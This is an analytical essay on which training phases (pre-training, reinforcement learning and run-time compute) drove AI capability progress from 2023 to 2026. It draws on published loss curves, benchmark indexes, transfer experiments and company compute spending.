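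Measuring those terms would be expensive. Testing four levels of run-time compute requires no new training, but testing four levels of pre-training with four of RL requires 16 RL runs. Shen's team could afford 36 because its largest model in those runs had only 680 million parameters. A company that repeated the experiment near the frontier would have to spend a large part of its training budget on models it never meant to release.

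## Which phase produced the progress of 2023 to 2026?

At OpenAI, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning together produced most of the measured progress between early 2023 and late 2025. In 2026, pre-training began to improve quickly again. Outsiders can see this because OpenAI (on 22 November 2026) and Anthropic (on 4 December) published the pre-training loss of successive generations of their models, which AI companies rarely share.

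We can use the records as a natural experiment by comparing models that happen to differ in one main respect. If two models have about the same pre-training loss but one scores much higher on tests, better pre-training probably doesn't explain the difference.

### One score for many tests

A comparison across several years needs a measure of ability that lasts that long, and single benchmarks don't. A test hard enough for a 2026 model tells us nothing about GPT-3.5, which would fail nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that works on the same principle:

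chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here a sets how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two more raise it to 88%. The calculation finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Since most models take several tests, it can compare two models that have no test in common.

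Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no meaningful zero, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more ability than 130. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where the size of each step also depends on the statistical model. A gain from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 160.

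Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it hasn't released.

The two companies' losses are harder to compare. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code that the models had not trained on, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Anthropic uses different text and different units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

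### Equal loss, different scores

The table compares loss and ability. The first two losses and the last come from OpenAI. The other losses and the AECI scores come from Kaplan's December post, as reported by Faisal and the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The public index scores, with 90% intervals, come from Epoch AI and provide an outside check.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI | ECI |
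|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – | 113 (105–118) |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – | 126 (121–130) |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 (124–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 (141–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (145–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 (135–139) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 | 134 (130–139) |
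| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 | 142 (140–143) |
| OpenAI's model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | – | – |

(GPT-3.5's index score is for a Turbo version from June 2023. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index and 18 points higher on Epoch AI's. The intervals for GPT-4o and o1 are far from overlapping, so measurement error can't explain the gap. The pattern lasted longer than the table shows. In OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 from December 2025 has nearly the same loss as GPT-4 from March 2023, but scores 27 points higher on the public index, at 153. GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5 and scores 21 points higher.

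DeepSeek's models show the same thing, and the comparison doesn't depend on either company's loss records. R1 started from the same base model as V3. V3 scores 133 on the public index. R1, released less than a month later, scores 140, and an updated R1 from May 2025 scores 142.

Better pre-training still helped during these years. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 reasons at length before answering, but GPT-4.5 has a lower loss and scores 9 or 10 points higher. Some of that gain probably came from better post-training, because GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model, matched GPT-4.5's index score two months later. o3 scores higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss, which fits Kaplan's conclusion that loss sets a rough lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. Kaplan raises this as an objection to using loss as a basis for limits on AI development.

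Pre-training research could have improved even while the loss stayed flat, because a developer can use a better method either to lower the loss or to reach the same loss with a smaller model that takes less compute to run. OpenAI probably did a good deal of the second. It sold GPT-4o for much less than GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 shows that it could train a base model with a lower loss by early 2025. Some of the credit for the gains at equal loss may therefore belong to pre-training, because smaller base models reduced the compute needed for both RL and long answers.

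### Reinforcement learning or longer answers?

The loss records can't divide the credit between RL and run-time compute, because o1 had much more of both than GPT-4o.

Toby Ord tried to separate the benefit of RL from the benefit of writing more tokens using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with different amounts of reasoning. He plotted its accuracy against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis, and the points fell close to a straight line. He then added Claude 3.6 Sonnet, assuming that 3.7 had started from it, and the older model lay slightly below the line. Ord took that vertical gap as the benefit of RL at an equal number of tokens, and the rest of the improvement as the benefit of writing more.

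| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Longer reasoning's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier estimated that each contributed about half of the improvement. They measured RL's contribution by turning off the newer model's reasoning. Even with reasoning off, the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so some of the improvement they attributed to RL came from longer answers.

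Ord's main assumption has held up well. If 3.7 had started from a better base model, RL's share would be even smaller, but Kaplan's figures show nearly equal losses for the two models. The mock AIME result is the least certain because a straight line can't continue past 100%, though Ord points out that an S-shaped curve would still leave RL with the smaller share.

A harder problem is that the two gains are not independent. On the MATH questions, the reasoning model could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens because of its RL training. Without RL, the 6 points and most of the 28 would disappear, while removing the extra tokens would eliminate only the 28. The percentages therefore don't measure how much each cause contributed, but they do show how much of the improvement a user has to pay for again with every answer, which was Ord's main concern. They also come from only one pair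 of models and three tests of mathematics and science.

Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 3 or 4 points higher on the index than 3.5. It had no reasoning mode, so the gain must have come mainly from better post-training. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 gained 4 points in the same way. The best comparison for run-time compute alone is between OpenAI's standard reasoning models and their Pro versions, which use more compute per answer. In Epoch AI's data, the Pro version scores 0.5 points higher for o3, 0.3 for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Each difference is within the margin of error, although the Pro version scores higher in all five cases.

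The first move to long reasoning therefore brought a large gain, but giving more reasoning to a model that already reasons brings a small one. From o1 to GPT-5.2, the standard models gained almost 11 points in a year while loss stayed nearly constant, which is more than any Pro version adds. Better RL is the most likely source of most of this gain, but the standard models may also have written longer answers in each generation, and the index doesn't adjust for length.

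Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the broader claim that companies have made progress by using ever more run-time compute. A reader of that post suggested a check using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. If the cost of running models on these tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does, progress is becoming more expensive relative to human work. If the cost doubles more slowly, the gains can't be coming only from longer runs.

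### The speed-up of 2024

Scores on the public index started to rise faster when RL and long reasoning arrived, as we would expect if they added a new source of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

Two lines drawn after the fact can fit almost any data, so *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested how well such lines predict later results. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, including a single straight line, an exponential, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. It then checked each curve's predictions for the following six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. The separate lines did best overall on three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started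 with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact rate is uncertain.

On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on such restricted conditions, but Epoch also had only about a year of earlier data, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, the subjects that suit RL best. We would expect a faster rise in these subjects if RL caused it, but that rise is weaker evidence that models improved faster at everything.

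*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that the acceleration may be partly an artefact of how benchmarks and models influence each other. Researchers write new tests for whatever the latest models are starting to do, and developers train for the tests that people watch. This could make both the ECI and the time horizon bend upwards in 2024, so their agreement doesn't count as two independent confirmations. The objection is a reason to doubt the exact slopes, but it doesn't easily explain the gap between GPT-4o and o1, which the ECI estimates from results on many of the same tests.

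Another view is that the speed-up was real but temporary. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* proposes that RL was quickly catching up with pre-training in scale, which could happen only once. Afterwards, progress would return to the old rate, with the trend less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The public index kept rising at about 14 points a year until at least the middle of 2026, which looks like evidence against a return to the old rate. But by then pre-training had started to improve faster too, and could have made up for a slowdown in the gains from RL.

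### Pre-training returns

In their analysis of 13 OpenAI models, Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to loss by release date, placing the change in slope where it best fit the data. In February 2026, the annual fall in loss increased from 0.022 to 0.156. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76, the loss of the model that began solving open mathematics problems, would take nearly seven years at the old rate and one year at the new rate. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the change doesn't depend on it, but the second line covers less than a year of releases.

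The fast progress may come from older research that was applied all at once. A full pre-training run takes so much compute that a developer rarely starts one, so it can collect ideas from small experiments for years and then use them all in the next large run. In that case, the loss would fall in a few big steps, and a line through two or three steps would look like a fast, steady trend. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, citing long-term research together with investment in compute. If this explanation is right, the rate of 0.156 a year may not last.

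More compute must have played some part. Under the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about 29% to 34% of the loss above the floor. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code. If it is 0.5, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 12 to 21 times as much effective compute. If it is 0.6, the same reduction takes about 40 to 85 times as much. These figures are only illustrations because they borrow constants from ordinary text, but increases of that size in under a year would be hard to achieve with extra chips alone.

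Anthropic's experience also suggests that better methods produced much of the progress. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and many used far less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. Faisal adds that outside estimates had been much higher. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research. This is consistent with the importance of better methods, because researchers need a lot of compute to find and test them.

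AI systems may also have helped to design the newer models. OpenAI says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, but attributes only a smaller part of the acceleration to automation. AI help is therefore a poor explanation for the break in February, though it may better explain later progress.

### Could the measure be at fault?

Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of how the company measured it. There are three possible weaknesses:

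- **One codebase.** All the text is OpenAI's own code. If the company trained its 2026 models on more code of a similar kind, their loss would fall more on this text than on others.
- **A changed tokeniser.** OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so it rises if the same text makes fewer tokens. Suppose the new method produces 5% fewer. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then equal about 0.86 in GPT-4's units, and much of the apparent standstill between the two would be an illusion.
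- **Little text.** OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small, so its average may not represent code in general.

The change of tokeniser mainly affects comparisons between GPT-4 and later models. It can't explain a break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokeniser again, and it doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 if all three used the newer tokeniser. The small sample is less of a problem than it seems because every model predicts the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises all their losses and the differences between them stay fairly stable.

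Microsoft has provided a partial check on the first weakness. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, reported that the base model for its MAI-2 has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text with the same tokeniser, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. So a second company reached a similar loss with its own training run. This shows that the low losses are real, but not that the models improved equally on other kinds of text, because both training runs could have favoured code. Suleyman suggests measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token, which would remove the tokeniser problem.

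### What the better base models added

The faster fall in loss didn't immediately produce an equally large gain in the public index. GPT-5.2 scored 153 in December 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in July 2026, a rate of about 13 points a year. Over the same period, the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.09, three times the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. If that earlier difference added 9 points, this drop should have added nearly 30. The actual gain was 8, and some of it presumably came from post-training. Either a given fall in loss adds less to the score of a model that already reasons well, or the index is less accurate near the top of its range.

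At Anthropic, the clearest jump came with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Anthropic had been gaining about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, putting it about five months ahead. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic credited human research, based on interviews with the people involved, but declined to give details. It also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, suggested that Anthropic had enlarged or improved pre-training. Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly afterwards, gives this idea some support because it scored only about 1 point above the old trend. A new post-training method would probably have helped both models, whereas a better base model would have helped only Mythos Preview. However, Anthropic may have finished most of the work on Opus 4.7 before such a method was ready.

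Progress at Anthropic then seems to have stayed faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarises METR's findings from a study with access to internal data. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved at about twice the earlier rate (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times), and METR thinks that help from AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that attribution.

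dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a single jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matches the data quite well. This would reconcile the two accounts, with human research producing the jump and AI help contributing to the faster pace after it. Neither version identifies the phase of training that improved. To find out, a company would have to give an old and a new base model the same post-training and compare their scores at the same number of tokens per answer.

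## Does general capability depend on some phases more than others?

Pre-training probably does the most to broaden a model's abilities. RL and run-time compute have since added a great deal, but mostly in fields where success is easy to check. How much each phase matters also depends on which of the two common meanings of "general capability" is used.

One meaning of general capability is breadth, or doing well across many unrelated tasks. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites Hendrycks and colleagues, who define artificial general intelligence as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. The other meaning is quick learning, or needing little experience to become competent at something new. Krakauer also cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that test scores measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training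 data.

A model can have broad skills without learning new tasks efficiently, or the reverse. If a developer trains a model on 1,000 tasks, one after another, it may still need as much data for the next task as it did for each of the others. A bright teenager would fail most of the 1,000 tasks but might learn a new one in an afternoon.

Dwarkesh Patel focuses on quick learning in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many. Counting everything a person sees and hears would narrow the gap, but Patel points out that blind and deaf people take in far less sensory data and are just as intelligent.

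Making models bigger won't close the gap. In the Chinchilla formula, when a model has the best balance of size and training text, its limited size adds about as much to its loss as its limited text does. An infinitely large model would have no loss from limited size, so it could have about twice as much loss from limited text and still match the original. Depending on which constants we use, it would need between a seventh and a ninth as much text. Patel estimates about a tenth.

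Models learn much faster within a session than in training. A few examples in the prompt can be enough, and the parameters don't change. A claim that models learn slowly may therefore be true only of training.

### The common factor in test scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

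Researchers often summarise such correlations with a principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, its share of the variation is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

For ten tests with r = 0.72 this gives 75%. For ten unrelated tests it gives 10%.

Several studies using this method or the closely related factor analysis have found large shares. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a factor that explained 66% of the variation among 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same share for eight sets of tasks in Danish. In human intelligence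 tests, the figure is typically 40% to 60%.

A common factor doesn't show that models have a single underlying ability. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, and this alone makes scores on different tests rise together. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, the main component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

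Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In a "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on a single ability, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

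The essay finds a little evidence for the contingent world in the second-largest component, which it calls "Claudiness", though this component was only borderline significant. Models that score high on it, mostly Claude models, are good at long tasks with tools but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and strength there didn't bring equal strength in mathematics.

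The common factor also can't be clearly attributed to one phase of training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the number of parameters explained only 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's factor. The other 75% didn't necessarily come from post-training, because the number of parameters is a rough measure of pre-training that leaves out the amount and quality of the text. An earlier analysis of 29 models found three factors instead of one. The largest, comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, which explained about half of its variation.

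Krakauer suggests that reasoning models weakened the common factor. On four benchmarks, the share of variation in scores that this factor explained fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024. We would expect a fall like this if RL had improved some skills much more than others. But the later group contained only four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would typically give a share of about 60%.

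### The argument for pre-training

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki gives pre-training the central role. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training a model to predict a huge, varied body of text gives it abilities that nobody specifically aimed for.
2. Prompting, fine-tuning and RL then bring out particular abilities that the model already has in latent form.
3. Surprising new abilities therefore come mainly from better pre-training, and pre-training loss can serve as a shared measure of general intelligence.

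There is good historical evidence that pre-training produces unplanned abilities. OpenAI trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 only to predict text, but GPT-2 was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples. Epoch AI contrasts early language models, which overtook specialised systems on many language tasks, with AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and couldn't do anything else.

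The language models' breadth could have come from predicting text or from the variety of the text. Comparing them with AlphaGo doesn't show which, because AlphaGo was trained on only one game, while the language models were trained on text about almost every subject. If the breadth came from variety, RL on enough different tasks might produce it too.

Anyone who claims that later phases only bring out latent abilities has to explain why some models' scores rose while their loss stayed the same, as happened between GPT-4o and o3. Kaplan points out that pre-training loss doesn't depend on RL, so it can't measure what a model gains from RL.

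Pachocki concedes this limit, but says that GPT-4 could already benefit from reasoning in writing, and that this is why OpenAI developed reasoning models. On this view, a base model about as good as GPT-4's already had the potential for o3's gains.

This defence risks making the claim impossible to test, because any later gain could be counted as latent. "Latent" needs a limit, such as success in a practical number of attempts, and by that standard RL has sometimes produced solutions that the base model didn't have. The evidence better fits the weaker claim that pre-training determines how much a model can gain from later phases. In the chess experiment, models with more pre-training improved more from the same increase in RL compute. Pre-training can be essential in this way even in years when most measured progress comes from RL.

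Pachocki also expects further transformative abilities to appear as loss approaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. If models at that level became good at things their developers hadn't trained them to do, and models with higher loss didn't when given the same post-training, that would be strong evidence for his view that general ability comes from pre-training.

### What RL can practise

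In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that RL will improve some abilities much more than others:

1. RL needs a way to score each attempt.
2. Models learn so little from one attempt that RL also needs a great many attempts from the same starting point.
3. Many valuable tasks can't be repeated like this.
4. Practice on repeatable tasks carries over only partly to the rest.

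Patel calls a task "grindable" if a model can attempt it many times in parallel under identical conditions. Coding is a prime example, because a developer can make a thousand copies of a program with a missing feature and set an agent to work on each. Buying something online is just as easy to score, because the order either goes through or doesn't. But Amazon would soon detect and block a thousand agents trying the same purchase, so the developer has to build imitations of shops, email services and office software, which takes a lot of human work.

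Patel thinks the difficulty of repeating tasks is an underrated reason why computer use has improved more slowly than coding. He also attributes the gap to the relative scarcity of good visual material in pre-training and to how quickly video fills the context window. Comparing computer use with coding therefore can't show how much of the delay comes from the difficulty of repeating tasks. Patel expects that difficulty to shrink once AI can build accurate imitations of websites and programs by itself.

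Some tasks would remain out of reach. Nobody can rerun an election campaign a thousand times to see which speech made the difference, and a new company may take years to succeed or fail. Patel gives winning court cases and trading profitably as further examples.

Even where practice is possible, it takes a lot of specialised data. Patel estimates that each skill needs at least hundreds of human experts to write examples, draw up marking guides and explain their reasoning. One job advertisement he describes is for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he takes this effort as a sign that models generalise poorly, since people don't need a special training phase for every program they might use at work.

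But companies would have a reason to buy this data even if models learned quickly. If a company trains a model to use spreadsheets, its customers don't each have to teach it. Patel accepts this for common tools. The size of the data industry therefore shows that specific training is worthwhile, but not that models can't generalise.

The main reply, which Patel himself gives, is that RL on millions of tasks in thousands of varied settings teaches habits that are useful everywhere. An agent that has repaired thousands of programs has practised planning, noticing errors, trying something else and continuing for hours. These habits might also help with a legal dispute or a new business, even though neither can be rehearsed.

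Patel doubts that the habits carry over that far. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that a model can perform worse when it handles longer contexts in use than it did in training. Patel infers that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, but concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark. Experiments on transfer between fields provide more direct evidence.

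### From mathematics to other fields

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One version learned by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce a larger model's correct solutions. The other learned by RL, with a reward only for correct answers. The table shows average scores on three groups of four tests.

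| Tests | Base model | Fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0%.)

RL and fine-tuning both taught the model mathematics, but fine-tuning made it much worse at simpler tasks. RL changed the model's choice of words much less, mainly affecting connecting words such as "but" and "so", while fine-tuning also changed many words that had nothing to do with the problem. This makes sense because RL trains the model on its own attempts, whereas fine-tuning pulls it towards another model's style.

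Much of the gain on other reasoning comes from a planning test, where the base model scored 10.7% and both trained versions scored more than 65%. The base model probably failed many of those questions because it didn't answer in the required form, so the gain overstates the improvement in reasoning. Without that test, the average gain is 9.5 points for RL and 0.9 for fine-tuning.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*, which compared 18 RL-trained models with the models they were trained from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the fields the RL covered and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere, though results for individual models varied greatly. Models trained on mathematics, code or both improved by 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 points on tests of law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

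The team then trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one area: mathematics, code, or other subjects that require knowledge. None improved significantly overall outside its own area, although training on mathematics did help with code. As mathematics training continued, the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics widened, then levelled off.

The two studies differ partly because they started from different kinds of models. Huan's team started from a base model, which still had to learn how to answer questions and reason at length. Hu's team excluded models that had only been through pre-training, so its models had already learned much of this. RL may therefore improve a model broadly at first, when it teaches the model to use its knowledge, and more narrowly after that. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

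Later experiments also found that RL does less damage than fine-tuning but doesn't reliably help in distant fields:

- *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) repeated the comparison on two other Qwen models with identical data. RL carried over well to science and common-sense questions, while fine-tuning sometimes made the models forget.
- *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that RL preserved a better balance of skills, but that gains outside mathematics were limited.
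- *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found only marginal gains in code and science after RL on mathematics. Larger models got worse at a logic puzzle.
- *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) covers RL on open-ended application tasks. Scores held up on five tests of other abilities, including long documents and mathematics, and some improved.

Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for these mixed results. They gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model the same mathematics training, and on many tests outside mathematics one improved while the other got worse. Qwen's solutions showed that RL had changed which strategies it used. For one programming problem, the original model tried three approaches in 16 attempts, while the RL-trained model used binary search every time.

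In the team's mathematical model, RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, and the change spreads to other problems that the language model treats as similar. This helps if the same strategies work on those problems, but hurts if they need a strategy that RL has suppressed. Fine-tuning strengthens only the strategies in the examples, so it is more likely than RL to suppress a useful one.

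These experiments support Patel's claim that practice carries over only partly, at least for RL on one or two subjects. They don't test the reply about training in thousands of varied settings, because the models were small, the runs were short and the training was narrow. A better experiment would keep total RL compute fixed, vary the number of kinds of task, and test the models on kinds left out of training. If scores on those tasks rose steadily with the variety of training tasks, RL could itself be a source of broad capability.

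### What extra thinking can reach

Run-time compute can be applied to any question, but whether it helps depends on the model's training. The model must have the parts of a solution, or be able to get them, and must be able to recognise a good answer when it produces one. Pre-training supplies most of the parts, and RL teaches the model to combine and check them.

For example, a tenant in the Faroe Islands might ask in Faroese, a language with fewer than 100,000 speakers, whether a landlord may keep a deposit. A student might ask for the answer to a competition mathematics problem.

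In pre-training, a model sees a huge amount of mathematics, and the theorems are the same in every language. It sees very little Faroese and even less about Faroese tenancy law. Danish and Icelandic text can help it understand a question about that law, and general knowledge of contracts can help it reason about the answer, but it can't learn a deadline from either if the deadline appears only in a local statute.

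In RL, a program can check thousands of attempts at the mathematics problem. For the tenancy question, the developer would need lawyers who read Faroese to grade the attempts, which would be slow and expensive. Training on mathematics is unlikely to substitute for training on legal questions, given the results of Hu's team.

To illustrate how much each phase could add, suppose the model has the necessary knowledge for 30% of such legal questions and answers 80% of those correctly. For competition problems, suppose it has the knowledge 95% of the time but finds a solution in only 20% of attempts.

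| Change | Legal questions answered correctly | Competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 19% |
| Pre-training halves the gaps in knowledge | 52% | 20% |
| RL halves the failures where the model has the knowledge | 27% | 57% |
| 20 attempts and a perfect checker | 30% | 94% |

These percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on their exact values. Each change helps most with whatever the model lacks. All 20 attempts lack the missing statute, but each new attempt at the mathematics problem may find a different approach. The perfect checker is also realistic only for mathematics. A vote among the legal answers would get close to 30% too, but the tenant couldn't tell which answers to trust.

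If the statute is online, though, a model with a search engine can find it, translate it and quote the relevant paragraph. Run-time compute would then fill the same gap as pre-training does in the table, and the tenant could check the quotation. RL on other subjects might also teach the model to search patiently and compare sources.

A long enough context might hold months of experience in a job. Patel mentions this possibility but objects that the model loses what it has learned when the session ends unless training adds it to the parameters.

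### Different meanings of "general"

Pachocki and Patel disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different things. Pachocki focuses on breadth, especially abilities that appear without anyone aiming for them. Patel asks how much experience a model needs to master something new. Better pre-training could keep adding unexpected abilities while models still need far more practice than people do to learn something new. In the argument about run-time compute, "general" instead describes a method that people can apply to any task, whether or not it helps.

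Benchmark indexes mostly measure breadth. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low on its index despite being very capable in its own field. A model could also score high because its developer had trained it separately for every kind of test. A rising index is therefore compatible with Patel's view that developers have mainly widened the range of training data.

The difference may not matter for much office work. Patel notes that many tasks done by engineers, analysts and accountants are common enough for developers to include in training. It matters more in jobs where people regularly face problems unlike any in the training data. Patel counts software engineering among these jobs, even though coding is one of the easiest skills to train with RL.

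## How do AI companies divide their compute, and what follows for forecasts?

The leading AI companies now seem to use more compute to develop models than to serve customers, and the final training run of a released model takes only a small part of that development compute. They rarely publish a breakdown by phase, so most of the evidence comes from company filings, press reports and occasional remarks.

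Anthropic provides the best recent figures. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that, and free access took at most $640 million. At least $5.93 billion therefore went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, about five times as much as a year earlier. The cost of serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold, while revenue grew 14-fold.

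OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About $9 billion of this was for research and development (R&D), based on projections cited in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that R&D compute made up 58% of all spending at Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open GLM models (reported in Awesome Capital, 2026).

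| Company | Period | Share of compute spending on R&D | Share on serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | about 56% | about 44% |
| Anthropic | first half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 49% |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34% |
| Z.ai | first half of 2025 | at least 83% | at most 17% |

(Z.ai's figures are limits. None of the companies in Epoch AI's comparison spent more than 70% of its money on compute, so 58% of all spending is at least 83% of compute spending.)

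These shares fit the earlier argument that training and serving should stay within a factor of ten of each other, but R&D includes a lot of run-time compute as well as training. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Anthropic uses Claude to run experiments, write and process training data, and carry out evaluations. Customer prices overstate the compute involved, since serving cost only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year.

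The serving share may also be too low. Cloud companies such as Amazon run Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that counting that compute would have raised Anthropic's total by roughly 25% at the end of 2025. If the filing also leaves it out, the serving share for 2026 could be as high as 47%. Anthropic says customers wanted more compute than it had, so it could have served more of them with the chips it used for research.

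### The cost of a final training run

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million and expects that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost slightly less, which would be about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Most of the rest probably went to experiments, as it did for the Olmo models.

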